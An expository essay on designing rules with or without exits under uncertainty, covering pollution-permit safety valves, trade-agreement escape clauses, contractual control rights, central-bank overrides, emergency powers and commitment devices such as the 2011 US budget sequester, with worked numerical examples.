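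She has two basic instruments. As Pizer (1997), in *Prices vs. Quantities Revisited*, explains, a tax fixes what firms pay for the last unit of abatement but leaves the amount uncertain, while tradable permits fix the amount and leave the cost uncertain. If the regulator knew all the costs and benefits, she could get the same result with either. Weitzman worked out which one does better when she doesn't. In his approximation, the expected advantage of the tax is

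$$\Delta = \frac{\sigma^2}{2C''^2}\,(B'' + C'')$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of her error about marginal cost. $C''$ is the rate at which marginal cost rises with more abatement, and $B''$ is the rate at which marginal benefit changes, which is negative because each further unit does less good. The tax is better if marginal cost rises faster than marginal benefit falls. A fixed quantity is better if benefits change abruptly at some point. Weitzman's example is the level of pollution at which a river becomes unfit for swimming.

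A tax or a cap can turn out badly wrong, so it may be better to use one in normal times and the other as a fallback. Roberts and Spence (1976), in *Effluent charges and licenses under uncertainty*, suggested combining them. In the simplest version, the government issues a fixed number of permits and promises to sell more at a ceiling price. In climate policy, this is called a safety valve. The system works like a cap until the permit price reaches the ceiling, and then it works like a tax.

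Suppose a regulator expects the marginal cost of abatement to be $6a$, where $a$ is the number of units abated, and estimates that each unit of pollution does harm of 60. She sets a cap that requires 10 units of abatement, because she expects the tenth unit to cost as much as the harm it prevents. But marginal cost turns out to be $12a$. Without a valve, the permit price rises to 120, and firms pay that much for the last unit of abatement even though it prevents harm of only 60. The total cost of abatement is ½ × 10 × 120 = 600.

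With a ceiling of 60, firms abate only while it is cheaper than buying another permit. They stop at 5 units, which cost ½ × 5 × 60 = 150, and buy 5 extra permits for 300. That payment goes to the government, so society doesn't lose it, but the extra pollution does 300 of harm. The total cost to society is 150 + 300 = 450, instead of 600.

The valve saves 450 in abatement costs over 5 units, or 90 per unit. It is worth having as long as the extra pollution does less than 90 of harm per unit. If the regulator has underestimated the harm, and it is really 150 per unit, the valve makes things much worse. She can limit this risk by offering only a few extra permits. With a reserve of 2 permits, firms have to abate 8 units, and the price rises past the ceiling to 96.

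| Rule | Units abated | Abatement cost | Total cost if each extra unit does harm of 60 | Total cost if it does harm of 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap with no valve | 10 | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| Ceiling of 60, reserve of 2 permits | 8 | 384 | 504 | 684 |
| Ceiling of 60, unlimited permits | 5 | 150 | 450 | 900 |

Murray, Newell and Pizer (2008) proposed such a limit, which they call an allowance reserve, in *Balancing Cost and Emissions Certainty*. They hoped it would bring together people who worry about costs and people who worry about emissions. The limit also addresses a problem that the one-year example leaves out. If firms can save permits for later years and expect prices to rise well above the ceiling, they will buy as many as they can now and store them. An unlimited valve would therefore let them undermine future caps.

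Costs can also turn out lower than expected. If marginal cost is only $3a$, the permit price at the cap is 30, and firms stop at 10 units even though the next few would each cost little more than 30 and prevent harm of 60. A price floor makes firms abate more. The regulator might, for example, refuse to sell permits for less than 45 and hold back any that don't sell. Firms then abate 15 units, and the extra 5 cost an average of 37.5 each. If the regulator sets both the floor and the ceiling at 60, and always sells or withdraws enough permits to keep the price there, she has in effect replaced the cap with a tax.

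When the harm per unit is constant, as in this example, a tax of 60 would be ideal, and the valve helps mainly by making a cap work more like a tax. Climate change comes close to this case. In the simulations in Pizer's *Combining price and quantity controls to mitigate global climate change* (2002), the best tax produced five times the expected gains of the best fixed quantity. He still recommends a cap with a valve, because governments find quantity targets more politically attractive, and because a cap with even a poorly chosen valve did much better than the same cap without one.

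The trigger is a public price, so no official has to declare an emergency, and a firm that wants relief has to pay for it. Once the price falls below the ceiling, firms stop buying extra permits, so the system needs no separate reopening rule. But the design assumes a high price means abatement is expensive. A trader who hoarded permits could also push the price to the ceiling, and the government would then issue extra pollution rights for no good reason.

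It also assumes that the government chose a sensible ceiling. The Congressional Research Service's *Global Climate Change* (2004) points out that a safety valve shifts much of the debate from the emission target to the valve's terms, especially its price. In the example, an industry that failed to weaken the cap could lobby for a ceiling of 24 instead. If it succeeded, firms would abate only 2 units, although the law would still appear to require 10.

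Without a valve, however, there might be no cap at all. *The "Safety Valve" and Climate Policy* (Jacoby and Ellerman, 2002) reports that advocates of a valve for the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on greenhouse gases, expected it to weaken opposition from people who feared high costs. Someone who believes that abatement will be cheap loses little by agreeing to a valve, since she expects that nobody will ever use it.

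### Paying for a way out of a trade agreement

Governments that promise each other low tariffs face a similar problem, but they have no market price that shows when the promise has become too hard to keep. That depends on the changing political pressure on each government to protect some industry at home, which other governments can't observe directly.

*The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) models two countries that decide every year whether to keep their tariffs low. Each gains in the short run by raising its own tariffs, and gains more in years when its industries lobby hard. If either cheats, both return to high tariffs for good. An escape clause lets a government raise its tariffs for a year, openly pay a penalty $k$, and then go back to the agreement without retaliation.

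Suppose raising tariffs is worth 2 to a government in an ordinary year and 10 in a bad year, one year in five is bad, and keeping the agreement alive is worth 8. If the penalty for using the escape clause is 1, the government uses it every year, and the agreement achieves almost nothing. If the penalty is 5, the government keeps its promise in ordinary years. In a bad year, it uses the clause, gains 10 − 5 = 5, and preserves an agreement worth 8.

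If the penalty is 12, using the escape clause is never worthwhile. In a bad year the government cheats instead, because it gains 10 and loses only 8 when the agreement collapses. The chance of ten years without a bad year in that country is about 11%. Rosendorff and Milner conclude that the penalty must be high enough to deter routine use of the clause but no higher than the value of future cooperation. With a prohibitive penalty, the agreement is no more durable than one without an escape clause. Governments that care little about the future need a lower penalty, because they lose less from a collapse.

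In this model, the government that wants relief decides whether the year is bad enough to trigger it. It doesn't have to prove anything, because the penalty discourages it from claiming relief in ordinary years. It pays the penalty voluntarily because its partners would otherwise treat the tariff as cheating. The trade organisation only has to check that the government has paid and tell the other members.

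This model also provides a strong argument for settling the terms early. The political scientist James Fearon had argued that the longer an agreement is likely to last, the harder governments will bargain over its terms, because they will be bound by them for longer. Rosendorff and Milner reply that an escape clause makes the original terms less final. When two governments negotiate the clause, neither knows which of them will need it first, so both have reason to choose a penalty that works well for whichever one does. During a crisis, the government under pressure would want a low penalty and its partner a high one.

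The argument is weaker if the countries differ. Rosendorff and Milner acknowledge that, from the start, a government that industries can easily capture will want an exit that is easy to use, while one that can resist them will want a harder one. They leave open how such governments would resolve this disagreement.

### Exits that cost nothing, and limits on repeated use

In practice, trade agreements usually set a maximum tariff and let governments charge less. Some could also allow a higher maximum for years of exceptional political pressure. In *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure and the GATT/WTO Escape Clause*, Bagwell and Staiger (2004) prove that this doesn't help if only the government itself knows how much pressure it faces and it can use the higher maximum without giving anything up. Any government that finds the normal maximum too low will say that the year is exceptional. Only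 the higher maximum then limits tariffs, so a single limit would work just as well.

A payment to the trading partner can solve this. If the payment rises in the right way with the tariff, and governments care enough about the future, each will choose the tariff that is best for the two countries together. But governments seldom pay each other cash for raising tariffs. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which governed most world trade from 1948, a government that used the escape clause had to offer other compensation, such as lower tariffs on other goods, or face retaliation. The World Trade Organization (WTO), which took over in 1995, dropped this requirement for the first three years of an escape that meets certain conditions.

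It introduced a waiting period instead. A government that protects an industry under the escape clause must then wait at least as long as the protection lasted before protecting that industry again. Bagwell and Staiger show how this can discourage unnecessary use. Suppose that escaping is worth 2, 5 or 9 to a government, with equal probability each year, and that it may not escape two years in a row. If it uses the clause whenever it can, it gains an average of 5.33 every second year, or 2.67 a year. If it waits whenever escaping is worth only 2, it gains an average of 2.8 a year. A patient government will therefore save the clause for years when escaping is worth more, and nobody has to check how much pressure it is under.

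Bagwell and Staiger prove that both countries can gain from such a rule. Their proof requires patient governments, an exceptional maximum only slightly above the normal one, and political pressure that is about equally likely to take any value in its range. The rule also relies on their assumption that pressure is independent from one year to the next, so a government that has just used the clause is no more likely than usual to need it again. An industry in long decline would need the clause again immediately, but the waiting period would block its use when pressure was high.

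Maggi and Staiger (2011), in *Optimal Design of Trade Agreements in the Presence of Renegotiation*, find that the best payment for escaping a trade agreement is less than full compensation for the other governments. Compensation between governments is wasteful because it typically takes the form of retaliatory tariffs, which also hurt the country imposing them. A higher payment deters more unjustified escapes but wastes more whenever a government has good reason to escape.

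They also find that if governments are fairly sure how much they will jointly gain or lose from free trade, a fixed right that can be changed only by mutual consent, such as the exporter's right to free trade, works better than an option to pay and escape. The option is better when the governments are very unsure, but in some circumstances the importing country can use it as a bargaining threat, and the exporter will pay it not to escape.

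### Room within the rule, or an exit with proof

A negotiator can also provide flexibility without a trigger by setting the maximum tariff higher than governments normally need. Governments can then respond to moderate pressure without asking anyone. *Cap and Escape in Trade Agreements* (Beshkar and Bond, 2017) compares this slack with an escape clause that requires proof. In the paper's model, a government can undergo a costly investigation that reveals how much political pressure it faces.

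A trade agreement can leave a small importer a lot of freedom over its tariffs, but not a large one, because the small importer's tariffs do little harm to others. In one case from the model, foreign producers supply twice as much as domestic ones at any given price, relative to the size of their country. Political pressure leads the importing government to give its own producers' profits 20% more weight than anything else. The tariff that is best for both governments together is then about 11%, whatever the importer's size. Left to itself, a country that makes up a tenth of the world market would choose about 14%, while one that makes up half of it would choose about 22%, because its tariff pushes down the price that foreign sellers receive.

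The best agreement of this kind may use both forms of flexibility. When pressure is low, the government picks its own tariff below the maximum, and when pressure is moderate, it charges the maximum. When pressure is high, it undergoes the investigation and may then charge whatever tariff is best for the two countries together. Escape begins when pressure is high enough that the joint gain from the higher tariff covers the cost of investigating. The importing government would like to escape at lower pressure, because it ignores the harm to its partner. If investigations become cheaper, governments can escape at lower pressure, and negotiators can agree on a lower maximum, because the maximum no longer has to accommodate the cases that escape now covers.

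The slack in WTO agreements broadly fits this account. In 2007, 54% of the tariff lines that Beshkar and Bond examined had a maximum above the tariff actually charged, but these lines accounted for only 22% of imports. Maximum tariffs were lower, and escapes more common, where the importing country had more power over world prices.

This trigger is the most demanding of those considered here, because it needs an investigator who can find out the truth. Beshkar and Bond assume that the investigation never makes mistakes about political pressure, but real investigators don't try to measure it. Under WTO rules, they check whether imports have surged and seriously injured a domestic industry. This substitution is reasonable to the extent that declining industries lobby hardest, as Beshkar and Bond suggest they usually do. But a government can come under heavy pressure from an industry that imports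 have barely touched, and it would then have no lawful escape under this clause, even if it was close to abandoning the agreement.

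## The case for leaving the crisis to someone's judgement

The triggers in the previous section work only if the designer has thought of the right thing to measure. People who favour judgement expect designers to get this wrong often. Designers can largely prepare for the crises they foresee, so the worst ones tend to be those that nobody described in advance. The rules should therefore designate someone to decide how to respond once a crisis begins, without prescribing the response.

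### Choosing a decision-maker

Hart (2001), in *Financial Contracting*, imagines a computer manufacturer and a software company signing a long-term contract in 1980. Ideally, it would have covered the rise of the internet, but nobody knew enough to write that clause. Economists call a contract incomplete if it doesn't cover every future contingency. The parties can still agree on who will make decisions when something unexpected happens.

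Ordinary company finance already works this way. Shareholders elect the board while the company can pay its debts, and creditors often gain some of the owners' powers if it goes bankrupt. The fallback changes who decides, but it doesn't specify whether to close a factory or replace the chief executive. The new decision-maker doesn't need unlimited power. Tirole (1999), in *Incomplete Contracts*, defines a decision right as the right to choose from an allowed set of decisions, so a contract can still rule out some decisions.

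In earlier work, Hart, Sanford Grossman and John Moore argued that control affects how hard people try. Someone who controls a project can carry out her own good ideas without asking permission, so she has more reason to look for them. In *An Incomplete Contracts Approach to Financial Contracting*, Aghion and Bolton (1992) concentrate on what happens once the project is running. In their model, the investor cares only about money. The entrepreneur, who has no money of his own, cares about money but also about private benefits such as his reputation and the satisfaction of running the project.

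In Hart's example, the entrepreneur owns 10% of the project and gets a private benefit worth 100 from continuing it. The investor owns the rest. If continuing would lose 200, it is better to close. The investor would do so, but the entrepreneur would not, because closing saves him only 20 and loses him the private benefit of 100. If continuing would lose 80, the project is worth keeping, since the private benefit exceeds the loss. The entrepreneur would keep it open, but the investor would close it to avoid losing 72, her share of the loss.

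The two can sometimes correct a bad decision by bargaining. When the loss is 200, the investor could pay the entrepreneur between 80 and 180 to close. But when the loss is 80 and the investor has control, the entrepreneur would have to pay the investor at least 72 to continue, and the entrepreneur has no money.

Aghion and Bolton's solution is to make control depend on an event that a court can verify. Suppose continuing the project would usually lose 200 when sales are poor and 80 when they are good. The contract can then give control to the investor if sales are poor and to the entrepreneur if they are good. The contract still needs a written trigger, but the trigger can be less accurate because the person in control looks at the situation before acting. If sales are poor but a large order has just arrived, continuing might earn 50. An investor with control would keep the project open,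 while a clause that closed it automatically would lose both the 50 and the private benefit of 100. The investor would still wrongly close the project if sales were poor but continuing would lose only 80.

Contracts between venture capitalists and young companies look much like this. Steven Kaplan and Per Strömberg, whose study Hart describes, examined 213 investments in 119 companies. Investors might gain control of the board if earnings or net worth fell below a set level, and founders kept or gained control as their companies did better. Hart points out that the theory also allows founders to lose control when their companies do well, since a very successful company may outgrow its founder. He suggests that contracts avoid this because a founder would have little reason to work for success if it led to her dismissal, and she might even waste money to make a good year look bad.

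Tirole discusses a theoretical difficulty with this approach. The people in these models cannot describe future events, yet they know how much control will be worth to them. Eric Maskin and Tirole showed in 1999 that people with so much foresight could often manage without control rights. They could wait for the event, describe it then, and use a system of reports and penalties to keep each other honest. But the systems that economists have proposed resemble the buyer-and-seller mechanism that broke down when people might have misperceived the quality, and that many laboratory participants refused to use. The argument for choosing a decision-maker is therefore partly that the cleverer alternatives don't work well in practice.

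### A central banker whom the government can overrule

A designer can also put one person in charge of the normal rule and let another override it, with a penalty for doing so. Susanne Lohmann analysed this arrangement in *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992).

Her model starts from a problem of time inconsistency, in which the best policy to announce is no longer the best one to carry out later. A government wants people to expect low inflation, but once they have agreed their wages on that basis, it can raise output by letting prices rise faster than they expected. Workers and employers foresee this and agree higher wages, so the country gets more inflation with no lasting gain in output.

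Kenneth Rogoff proposed in 1985 that governments should appoint a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. Debelle and Fischer explain in *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be* that such a banker also does too little to counter a recession. They find that industrialised countries with more independent central banks tended to lose more output in recessions. Lohmann keeps Rogoff's banker but lets the government dismiss or overrule the banker at a fixed cost.

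A simplified version shows how this works. Let $\pi$ be inflation, $\pi^e$ the inflation that people expected when they set wages, $s$ the size of a slump and $y$ the resulting level of output relative to normal, all in percent. The government shares the public's preferences, and its loss is

$$L = \pi^2 + (y-2)^2, \qquad \text{where } y = \pi - \pi^e - s$$

It therefore dislikes inflation but would like output to be 2% above normal. In nine years out of ten there is no slump, and in the tenth $s$ is 10. The banker cares only about inflation, so she would always choose zero inflation if nobody could overrule her.

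Each year, the government has a preferred rate of inflation, and a rate $g$ points away from it adds $2g^2$ to the government's loss. If overruling the banker adds $c$ to its loss, the government puts up with any gap of up to $\sqrt{c/2}$, which is 1.5 points when $c$ is 4.5.

In an ordinary year, the government would then prefer inflation of about 1.2%. Overruling the banker would reduce its loss by only 3.1, so she can keep inflation at zero. In a slump, it would prefer 6.2% and would overrule a banker who insisted on zero. She therefore raises inflation to 4.7%, just close enough to 6.2% that overruling her is not worthwhile, so the government never has to use its power. She dislikes doing this, but the government would otherwise set inflation at 6.2%.

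| Cost of overruling the banker | Inflation in an ordinary year | Inflation in a slump | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5% | 7.5% | 22.5 |
| 2 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 14.5 |
| 4.5 | 0 | 4.7% | 13.7 |
| 32 | 0 | 2.1% | 15.1 |
| 72 or more | 0 | 0 | 18.0 |

If the cost of overruling her is too low, she has to give way even in ordinary years, and if it is too high, she does little in a slump. The best cost in this example is 4.5, slightly more than it takes to keep ordinary inflation at zero, because people expect the banker to give way in a slump and allow for it in the wages they set every year. A government with a stronger temptation needs a higher cost. If it wanted output 4% above normal, for example, the best cost would be 12.5.

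Lohmann's own banker also cares a little about output, so she responds somewhat to small shocks and, as Debelle and Fischer note, proportionately more to large ones. Mihov and Sibert (2002), in *Credibility and Flexibility with Monetary Policy Committees*, doubt that a government could set this up. It would have to choose the banker's preferences and the cost of overruling her precisely, and people would have to believe that it would intervene only in a crisis. British law lets the Treasury instruct the Bank of England for a limited time in "extreme economic circumstances". Nobody has agreed what those are, so an opportunistic government could step in merely because it was convenient.

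Lohmann (2003) argues in *Why Do Institutions Matter* that the cost of an override comes from the people watching. Voters can throw a government out, but they may not be able to tell a justified override from an opportunistic one. When German unification pushed the Bundesbank towards a monetary policy that didn't suit France, the French government had a good reason to abandon its exchange-rate peg to the German mark, but few voters would have followed the explanation. Banks, trade unions and academic economists can follow such explanations but have less power to punish. The Bundesbank regularly missed its own monetary targets, explained why to this smaller audience, and kept its reputation. Lohmann thinks a government needs several audiences of both kinds. The cost then depends on the circumstances, which is better than a fixed cost if the audiences judge well, but nobody can set it exactly.

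The model also assumes that a large shock is a good reason to give way. The Brookings Institution's *Challenges to independence* argues the opposite about shocks that raise prices and lower real incomes. Monetary policy can't fully offset these shocks, but they anger the public and increase the pressure for short-term relief. A government may therefore be most willing to override the central bank when the bank most needs to resist.

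### Emergency powers without a definition of emergency

Political philosophers made this argument about the state long before economists made it about contracts. John Locke, in the second of his *Two Treatises of Government* (1689), gave rulers a prerogative, a power to act for the public good where the law is silent and sometimes against the law. He reasoned that lawmakers cannot foresee every accident, and that a legislature may be too slow or not in session. A ruler might, for example, need to pull down an innocent man's house to stop a fire from spreading, even if the law forbids it. Locke expected the people to accept such acts when they served the public good. If the people and the ruler disagreed about that, no judge on earth could settle the matter, and Locke allowed the people to resist.

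Oren Gross and Mark Tushnet have proposed something similar for modern democracies. As Ackerman (2004) describes their idea in *The Emergency Constitution*, officials who need to break the law in an emergency should openly admit it, and their fellow citizens can later approve what they did or hold them liable. This keeps courts from stretching the law to cover emergency measures and so creating precedents that outlast the crisis. But Ackerman worries that officials who have made a virtue of lawlessness will stir up more panic and use it to stay in power.

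The German jurist Carl Schmitt, who later joined the Nazi party, went further in *Political Theology* (1922), which opens: "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception." Schmitt argued that no law can specify beforehand what counts as an extreme emergency or what it will take to end one, so a constitution can at most name who may act. Hart reasons similarly about contracts, but Aghion and Bolton's investor takes control only after an event that a court can verify, whereas Schmitt's sovereign also decides whether there is an emergency, and no court can review that decision.

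Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, two American law professors, defend strong executive power on more practical grounds in *The Executive Unbound* (2010). They argue that legislatures and courts know less than the executive in a crisis, act more slowly, and don't want the blame for obstructing it. Both therefore tend to defer, and the statutes meant to restrain the executive contain vague standards that give it room to do what it wants. Posner and Vermeule expect politics to limit presidents where the law fails to. A president needs public support, and one who wants people to trust him has reason to accept limits, perhaps by appointing members of the other party to important posts.

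### When the person who decides gains from a crisis

The main objection to all of these proposals is that whoever gets extra power in an emergency has a reason to declare one. The trigger is self-judging if that person also decides whether the conditions are met. Ackerman adds that a governing party can use an emergency to win elections by telling voters that patriots should rally around the government.

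The Roman Republic dealt with this by separating the decision to declare an emergency from the power to govern in it. The Senate could propose that the two consuls, its ordinary chief executives, appoint a dictator. The consul who made the appointment could not appoint himself, so he had reason to resist unless the danger was real. The dictator had vast military and police powers, but he depended on the Senate for money and could not start an offensive war. He had to leave office after six months, and nobody could renew his term. According to Ackerman, Rome appointed about ninety dictators over three hundred years, and none of them broke the time limit. Sulla and Julius Caesar later revived the title without the limit, so it worked only while powerful men were willing to obey it.

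Ackerman doesn't think a modern democracy could copy this. Voters choose experienced politicians to lead them, and it would be odd to replace a Winston Churchill just as the war began. He proposes to leave the government in place but make its emergency powers increasingly hard to keep. He has in mind the aftermath of terrorist attacks, when the authorities might detain many people without the usual evidence.

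The executive could act alone for one week if the legislature was in session, or two weeks if it was not. After that, emergency powers would lapse unless the legislature voted to continue them, and each renewal would require a larger majority. In a chamber of 100 members who all vote, with renewals every two months, the thresholds would work like this:

| Stage of the emergency | Votes needed to continue | Votes that can end it |
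|---|---|---|
| First week or two | None | None |
| Next two months | 51 | 50 |
| Two months after that | 60 | 41 |
| Two months after that | 70 | 31 |
| Every two months from then on | 80 | 21 |

A governing party with 55 seats could approve the first period alone. It would then need 5 votes from other parties, then 15, then 25. Ackerman expects this to make the government use its powers more gently from the start, because it will need its opponents' votes later. The rising requirement also helps legislators who have doubts but fear looking weak. They can vote for the emergency powers at first, when their opposition wouldn't have stopped them, and vote against them once the public is calmer.

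When an emergency ends, the threshold for declaring another falls on the same timetable. If the last vote required 80%, a new emergency would require 80% at first, 70% after two months, then 60%, then a simple majority. This resembles the waiting period in the WTO's escape clause, except that a large enough majority can still act at once after another attack. Ackerman prefers this to a fixed limit like Poland's, where an emergency can last 90 days and the lower house can extend it only once, by 60 days. He argues that if the danger outlasts the limit, the government will be tempted to ignore the law.

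The thresholds give the government a new reason to hide embarrassing facts, since it can't rely on party loyalty to win the later votes. Ackerman would therefore give opposition parties a majority on the oversight committees, along with immediate access to all government documents.

South Africa's constitution has a simpler version. A simple majority can approve an emergency for up to 21 days and then extend it for up to three months, but every later extension requires 60%. In 1999 the African National Congress won 266 of the 400 seats, or 66.5%, so it could have renewed an emergency indefinitely on its own. It would have needed 14 more votes to reach Ackerman's 70% threshold and 54 more to reach 80%.

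These rules leave the definition of an emergency fairly open. Ackerman thinks a written definition achieves little by itself, because a president can always find good lawyers to argue that the situation meets it. The definition becomes more useful when the president has to keep returning to the legislature, since undecided members can point to the gap between it and the facts. But he admits that no legal structure will protect civil liberties if attacks become too frequent. His own thresholds could fail in this way, because each new attack could produce another 80% majority.

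Posner and Vermeule would rely more on public opinion, but that may not be enough. After President Trump declared a national emergency at the southern US border in 2019, 37% of Americans supported the declaration and 55% opposed it in one poll (cited in Weitzman 2021). Both houses of Congress voted to end the emergency, but Trump vetoed their resolution. Under Ackerman's rules, the emergency would have lapsed at the first vote.

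How much discretion to allow may depend on what the decision-maker knows that others don't. Walsh (2017), in *Monetary Theory and Policy*, describes a result by Susan Athey, Andrew Atkeson and Patrick Kehoe for a central bank with private information about the economy. Under certain conditions, the best arrangement lets the bank choose any inflation rate up to a fixed maximum, which should be lower the more the bank is tempted to inflate. If the bank has little private information, it should have no discretion.

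## The case for commitment without an exit

With either a written fallback or a trusted decision-maker, people know that the normal rule will sometimes not apply. People who want no exit think this defeats the rule's purpose. Many rules exist to change what people do beforehand, such as where they build or how much they invest in cleaner equipment. If people expect relief, they will act as though the rule did not exist, and their choices will then produce the emergency that makes relief look necessary.

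### A promise not to help

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gave this argument its standard form. One of its examples is a flood plain where it would be best if nobody built houses. But once the houses exist, the best policy is to protect them with dams and levees. People know this, so they build there, and army engineers then build the levees.

Suppose a plot by the river is worth 20 more to a family than one on the hill, but floods would do an average of 50 in damage to a house there. The government promises never to compensate anyone for flood damage. A family that believes this stays on the hill, because moving to the river would leave it 30 worse off.

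Now suppose a hundred families build by the river anyway, and it floods. Refusing to pay can no longer stop them from building. Paying would shift the loss from families it might ruin to taxpayers who would each hardly notice it, so a government that cares about its citizens pays, say, 40 of every 50 lost. Families who foresee this weigh a gain of 20 against a loss of 10, and they build. Each house brings a gain of 20 and a loss of 50, so the country is 30 worse off per house, or 3,000 in total.

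This problem, called time inconsistency, can arise even when a government is unselfish and far-sighted. Kydland and Prescott assume that policymakers share the public's goals and know exactly what their actions will do. The official who pays has considered every future effect of her decision. But people built houses there because they expected her to pay, and she can't change what they expected after the flood has happened.

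The government's promise can keep the plain empty even if families think there is only a 50% chance that it will be kept. A family that puts the chance of compensation at $q$ expects to bear a loss of $50-40q$, so it builds only if $q$ is above 3/4.

Kydland and Prescott argue for rules over discretion, but a rule can still allow exits. As the St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* explains, a rule can require the same response every time ("no flood relief, period") or set different responses for different circumstances. In the example, an exception for extraordinary floods that covered 40% of the damage would do no harm, because families would still expect to lose 34 and would stay on the hill. The case against it is that officials have to decide which floods are extraordinary while ruined families are asking for help. If they stretch the exception until it covers 80% of the damage, the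 expected loss drops to 18 and the families build.

Levees raise a further difficulty because the government builds them for a whole neighbourhood. If a levee costs 3,000 and prevents damage of 50 per house, it is worth building only for more than 60 houses. A family building alone would get no levee, but a family that expected a hundred others to build could safely join them. The promise therefore fails when enough people ignore it together. Kydland and Prescott point to a more direct remedy, a law against building on the plain, which spares the government having to refuse help later.

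### Rescuing a bad investment

The Hungarian economist János Kornai described a similar problem in socialist economies and called it the soft budget constraint. In an appreciation quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Janos Kornai and the soft budget constraint* (2021), Gérard Roland explains that loss-making state enterprises never shut down. They therefore kept demanding more inputs and barely responded to prices, which led to shortages throughout the economy.

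Economists have since applied the idea to bailouts in general. Maskin and Xu (2001), in *Soft Budget Constraint Theories*, treat it as a commitment problem, and The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics describes an investor who would like to rule out a bailout but ends up choosing one. Suppose a bank lends a factory 100. The factory spends the money and will repay nothing unless the bank lends another 50, in which case it will repay 80. The bank gains 30 by lending again, although it still loses 70 overall. A manager who expects the second loan can start a project he would have avoided if running out of money meant closing.

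Even an unsympathetic banker would rescue the factory, because the bank doesn't act out of sympathy. But a bank with nothing left to lend could not rescue it, and a manager who knew this would be more careful.

### The advantage of having no choice

Thomas Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) generalised this point: being unable to give way can be an advantage in a negotiation. Suppose a buyer values a house at $20,000, and the seller knows this but would accept $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable $5,000 bet with a third person that he won't pay more than $16,000 for the house. Any higher price would now cost him more than $21,000, including the lost bet, so he would rather walk away. Once the seller knows about the bet, she can see that he won't pay more than $16,000.

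The bet stops working if the buyer can get out of it. Schelling notes that the seller could offer the third person a small sum to release the buyer, and threaten to accept $16,000 if the third person refuses. The third person has reason to agree, because he would collect nothing on the bet if the house sold at that price. A commitment binds only if the other party to it is hard to reach or has no reason to renegotiate.

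Many everyday arrangements rely on this. Schelling mentions time locks on bank vaults, trucks with signs saying that the driver doesn't control the alarm, and a Yale rule that stopped instructors from changing recorded grades. A vault manager who cannot open the door is less useful to a robber. An AI developer that promised to pause at a stated capability, whatever its rivals did, would be trying to bind itself in a similar way.

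Some environmental groups opposed a price ceiling on pollution permits, arguing that it breaks the cap. Their case is stronger if firms can influence their own costs. In the earlier permit example, the cap required 10 units of abatement, the marginal cost was $12a$ and the ceiling was 60. Suppose the industry could lower marginal cost to $6a$ by spending 250 on new equipment. Under a firm cap, the equipment would cut its abatement bill from 600 to 300, so it would invest. With the ceiling, it would spend 450 on abatement and extra permits without the equipment, and 300 on abatement with it. The equipment would save only 150, so the industry would keep its higher abatement costs and buy extra permits instead.

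This result is bad only if pollution does enough harm. If each unit does harm of 150, the total cost to society, including the cost of equipment, is 900 with the ceiling and 550 with the firm cap. If each unit does harm of 60, the total is 450 with the ceiling and 550 with the firm cap, and the industry is right not to invest. Much of this dispute is therefore about how harmful pollution is. Someone who thinks the ceiling is too low will object to it even if she trusts the government to keep its promises.

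### A fallback that is meant to hurt

A designer who can't remove every exit can try to make the remaining one so unpleasant that nobody will use it, whereas a safety valve is meant to work well when people need it. Schelling analysed threats that would hurt both sides and that the threatener would not want to carry out. She gains only if the threat succeeds, so she wants to look certain to act. As Schelling put it, "the more certain the contingent fulfillment is, the less likely is actual fulfillment."

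Budget votes show how this affects bargaining. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) studies an official, such as a school superintendent, who wants as much money as possible and proposes a budget that voters can only accept or reject. If they reject it, spending goes to the reversion point, a level fixed by law.

Suppose the decisive voter would like to spend 100, and dislikes spending too much exactly as much as spending too little. She accepts any proposal that is no further from 100 than the reversion point is:

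| Spending if voters reject the proposal | Largest budget the superintendent can get |
|---|---|
| 0 | 200 |
| 50 | 150 |
| 90 | 110 |
| 120 | 120, by leaving the reversion point in place |

A painful fallback produces agreement here, but it also lets the superintendent get twice what the voter wants. Romer and Rosenthal point out that voters can be better off if he is allowed to raise some taxes without their approval, because then he can't threaten them with having no schools.

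Oregon used such votes to set school budgets, and in many districts the fallback budget was too low to keep the schools open. In *If at First You Don't Succeed*, Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982) examined 111 districts that voted in 1971. Voters in 69 of them passed the first proposal, and the other 42 passed one by the fourth vote. Failure to pass a budget was rare, but it closed schools in some districts for several months. From 1987 the fallback was at least the previous year's spending. In *The twilight of the setter*, Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal find that this sharply limited officials' ability to threaten voters with the fallback.

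National governments also differ in what happens when a budget fails. According to the OECD's *Effective budget oversight*, most member countries are more likely to adopt a temporary budget than to cut off the government's money. Germany lets the government keep spending at the level last approved, while Finland lets it spend under its own proposal for an interim period. By Romer and Rosenthal's reasoning, the German rule helps whoever is happiest with last year's budget, because they lose least by waiting. The Finnish rule helps the government and gives a parliament that dislikes the proposal more reason to settle quickly. If spending fell to zero, both sides would be under pressure, but the side that minded less would have the advantage.

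### The automatic cuts of 2011

The U.S. Congress has repeatedly tried to put itself under this kind of pressure with the sequester, an automatic and largely uniform cut to every programme that the law does not exempt. Congress first adopted it in 1985, in the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings law. The Congressional Research Service's *Sequestration as a Budget Enforcement Process* (2025) quotes Phil Gramm, one of the law's authors, as saying that the aim was never to trigger the cuts, only to use the threat of them to force a compromise.

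In August 2011, Congress had to raise the legal limit on federal borrowing, and Republicans demanded spending cuts in return. The Budget Control Act gave a committee of six Republicans and six Democrats until November 23 to find savings of $1.5 trillion over ten years. If Congress did not enact at least $1.2 trillion by January 2012, automatic cuts would begin a year later. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Sequestration and Its Impact on Non-Defense Appropriations* puts the automatic cuts at $54.7 billion a year from defence and the same from other programmes.

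The committee gave up two days before its deadline. Congress then postponed the cuts by two months and reduced the first year's total by $24 billion, but could not agree on a replacement. The cuts took effect on March 1, 2013, and removed $85 billion from that year's funding. Because they were meant as a threat, nobody had tried to design them as good policy.

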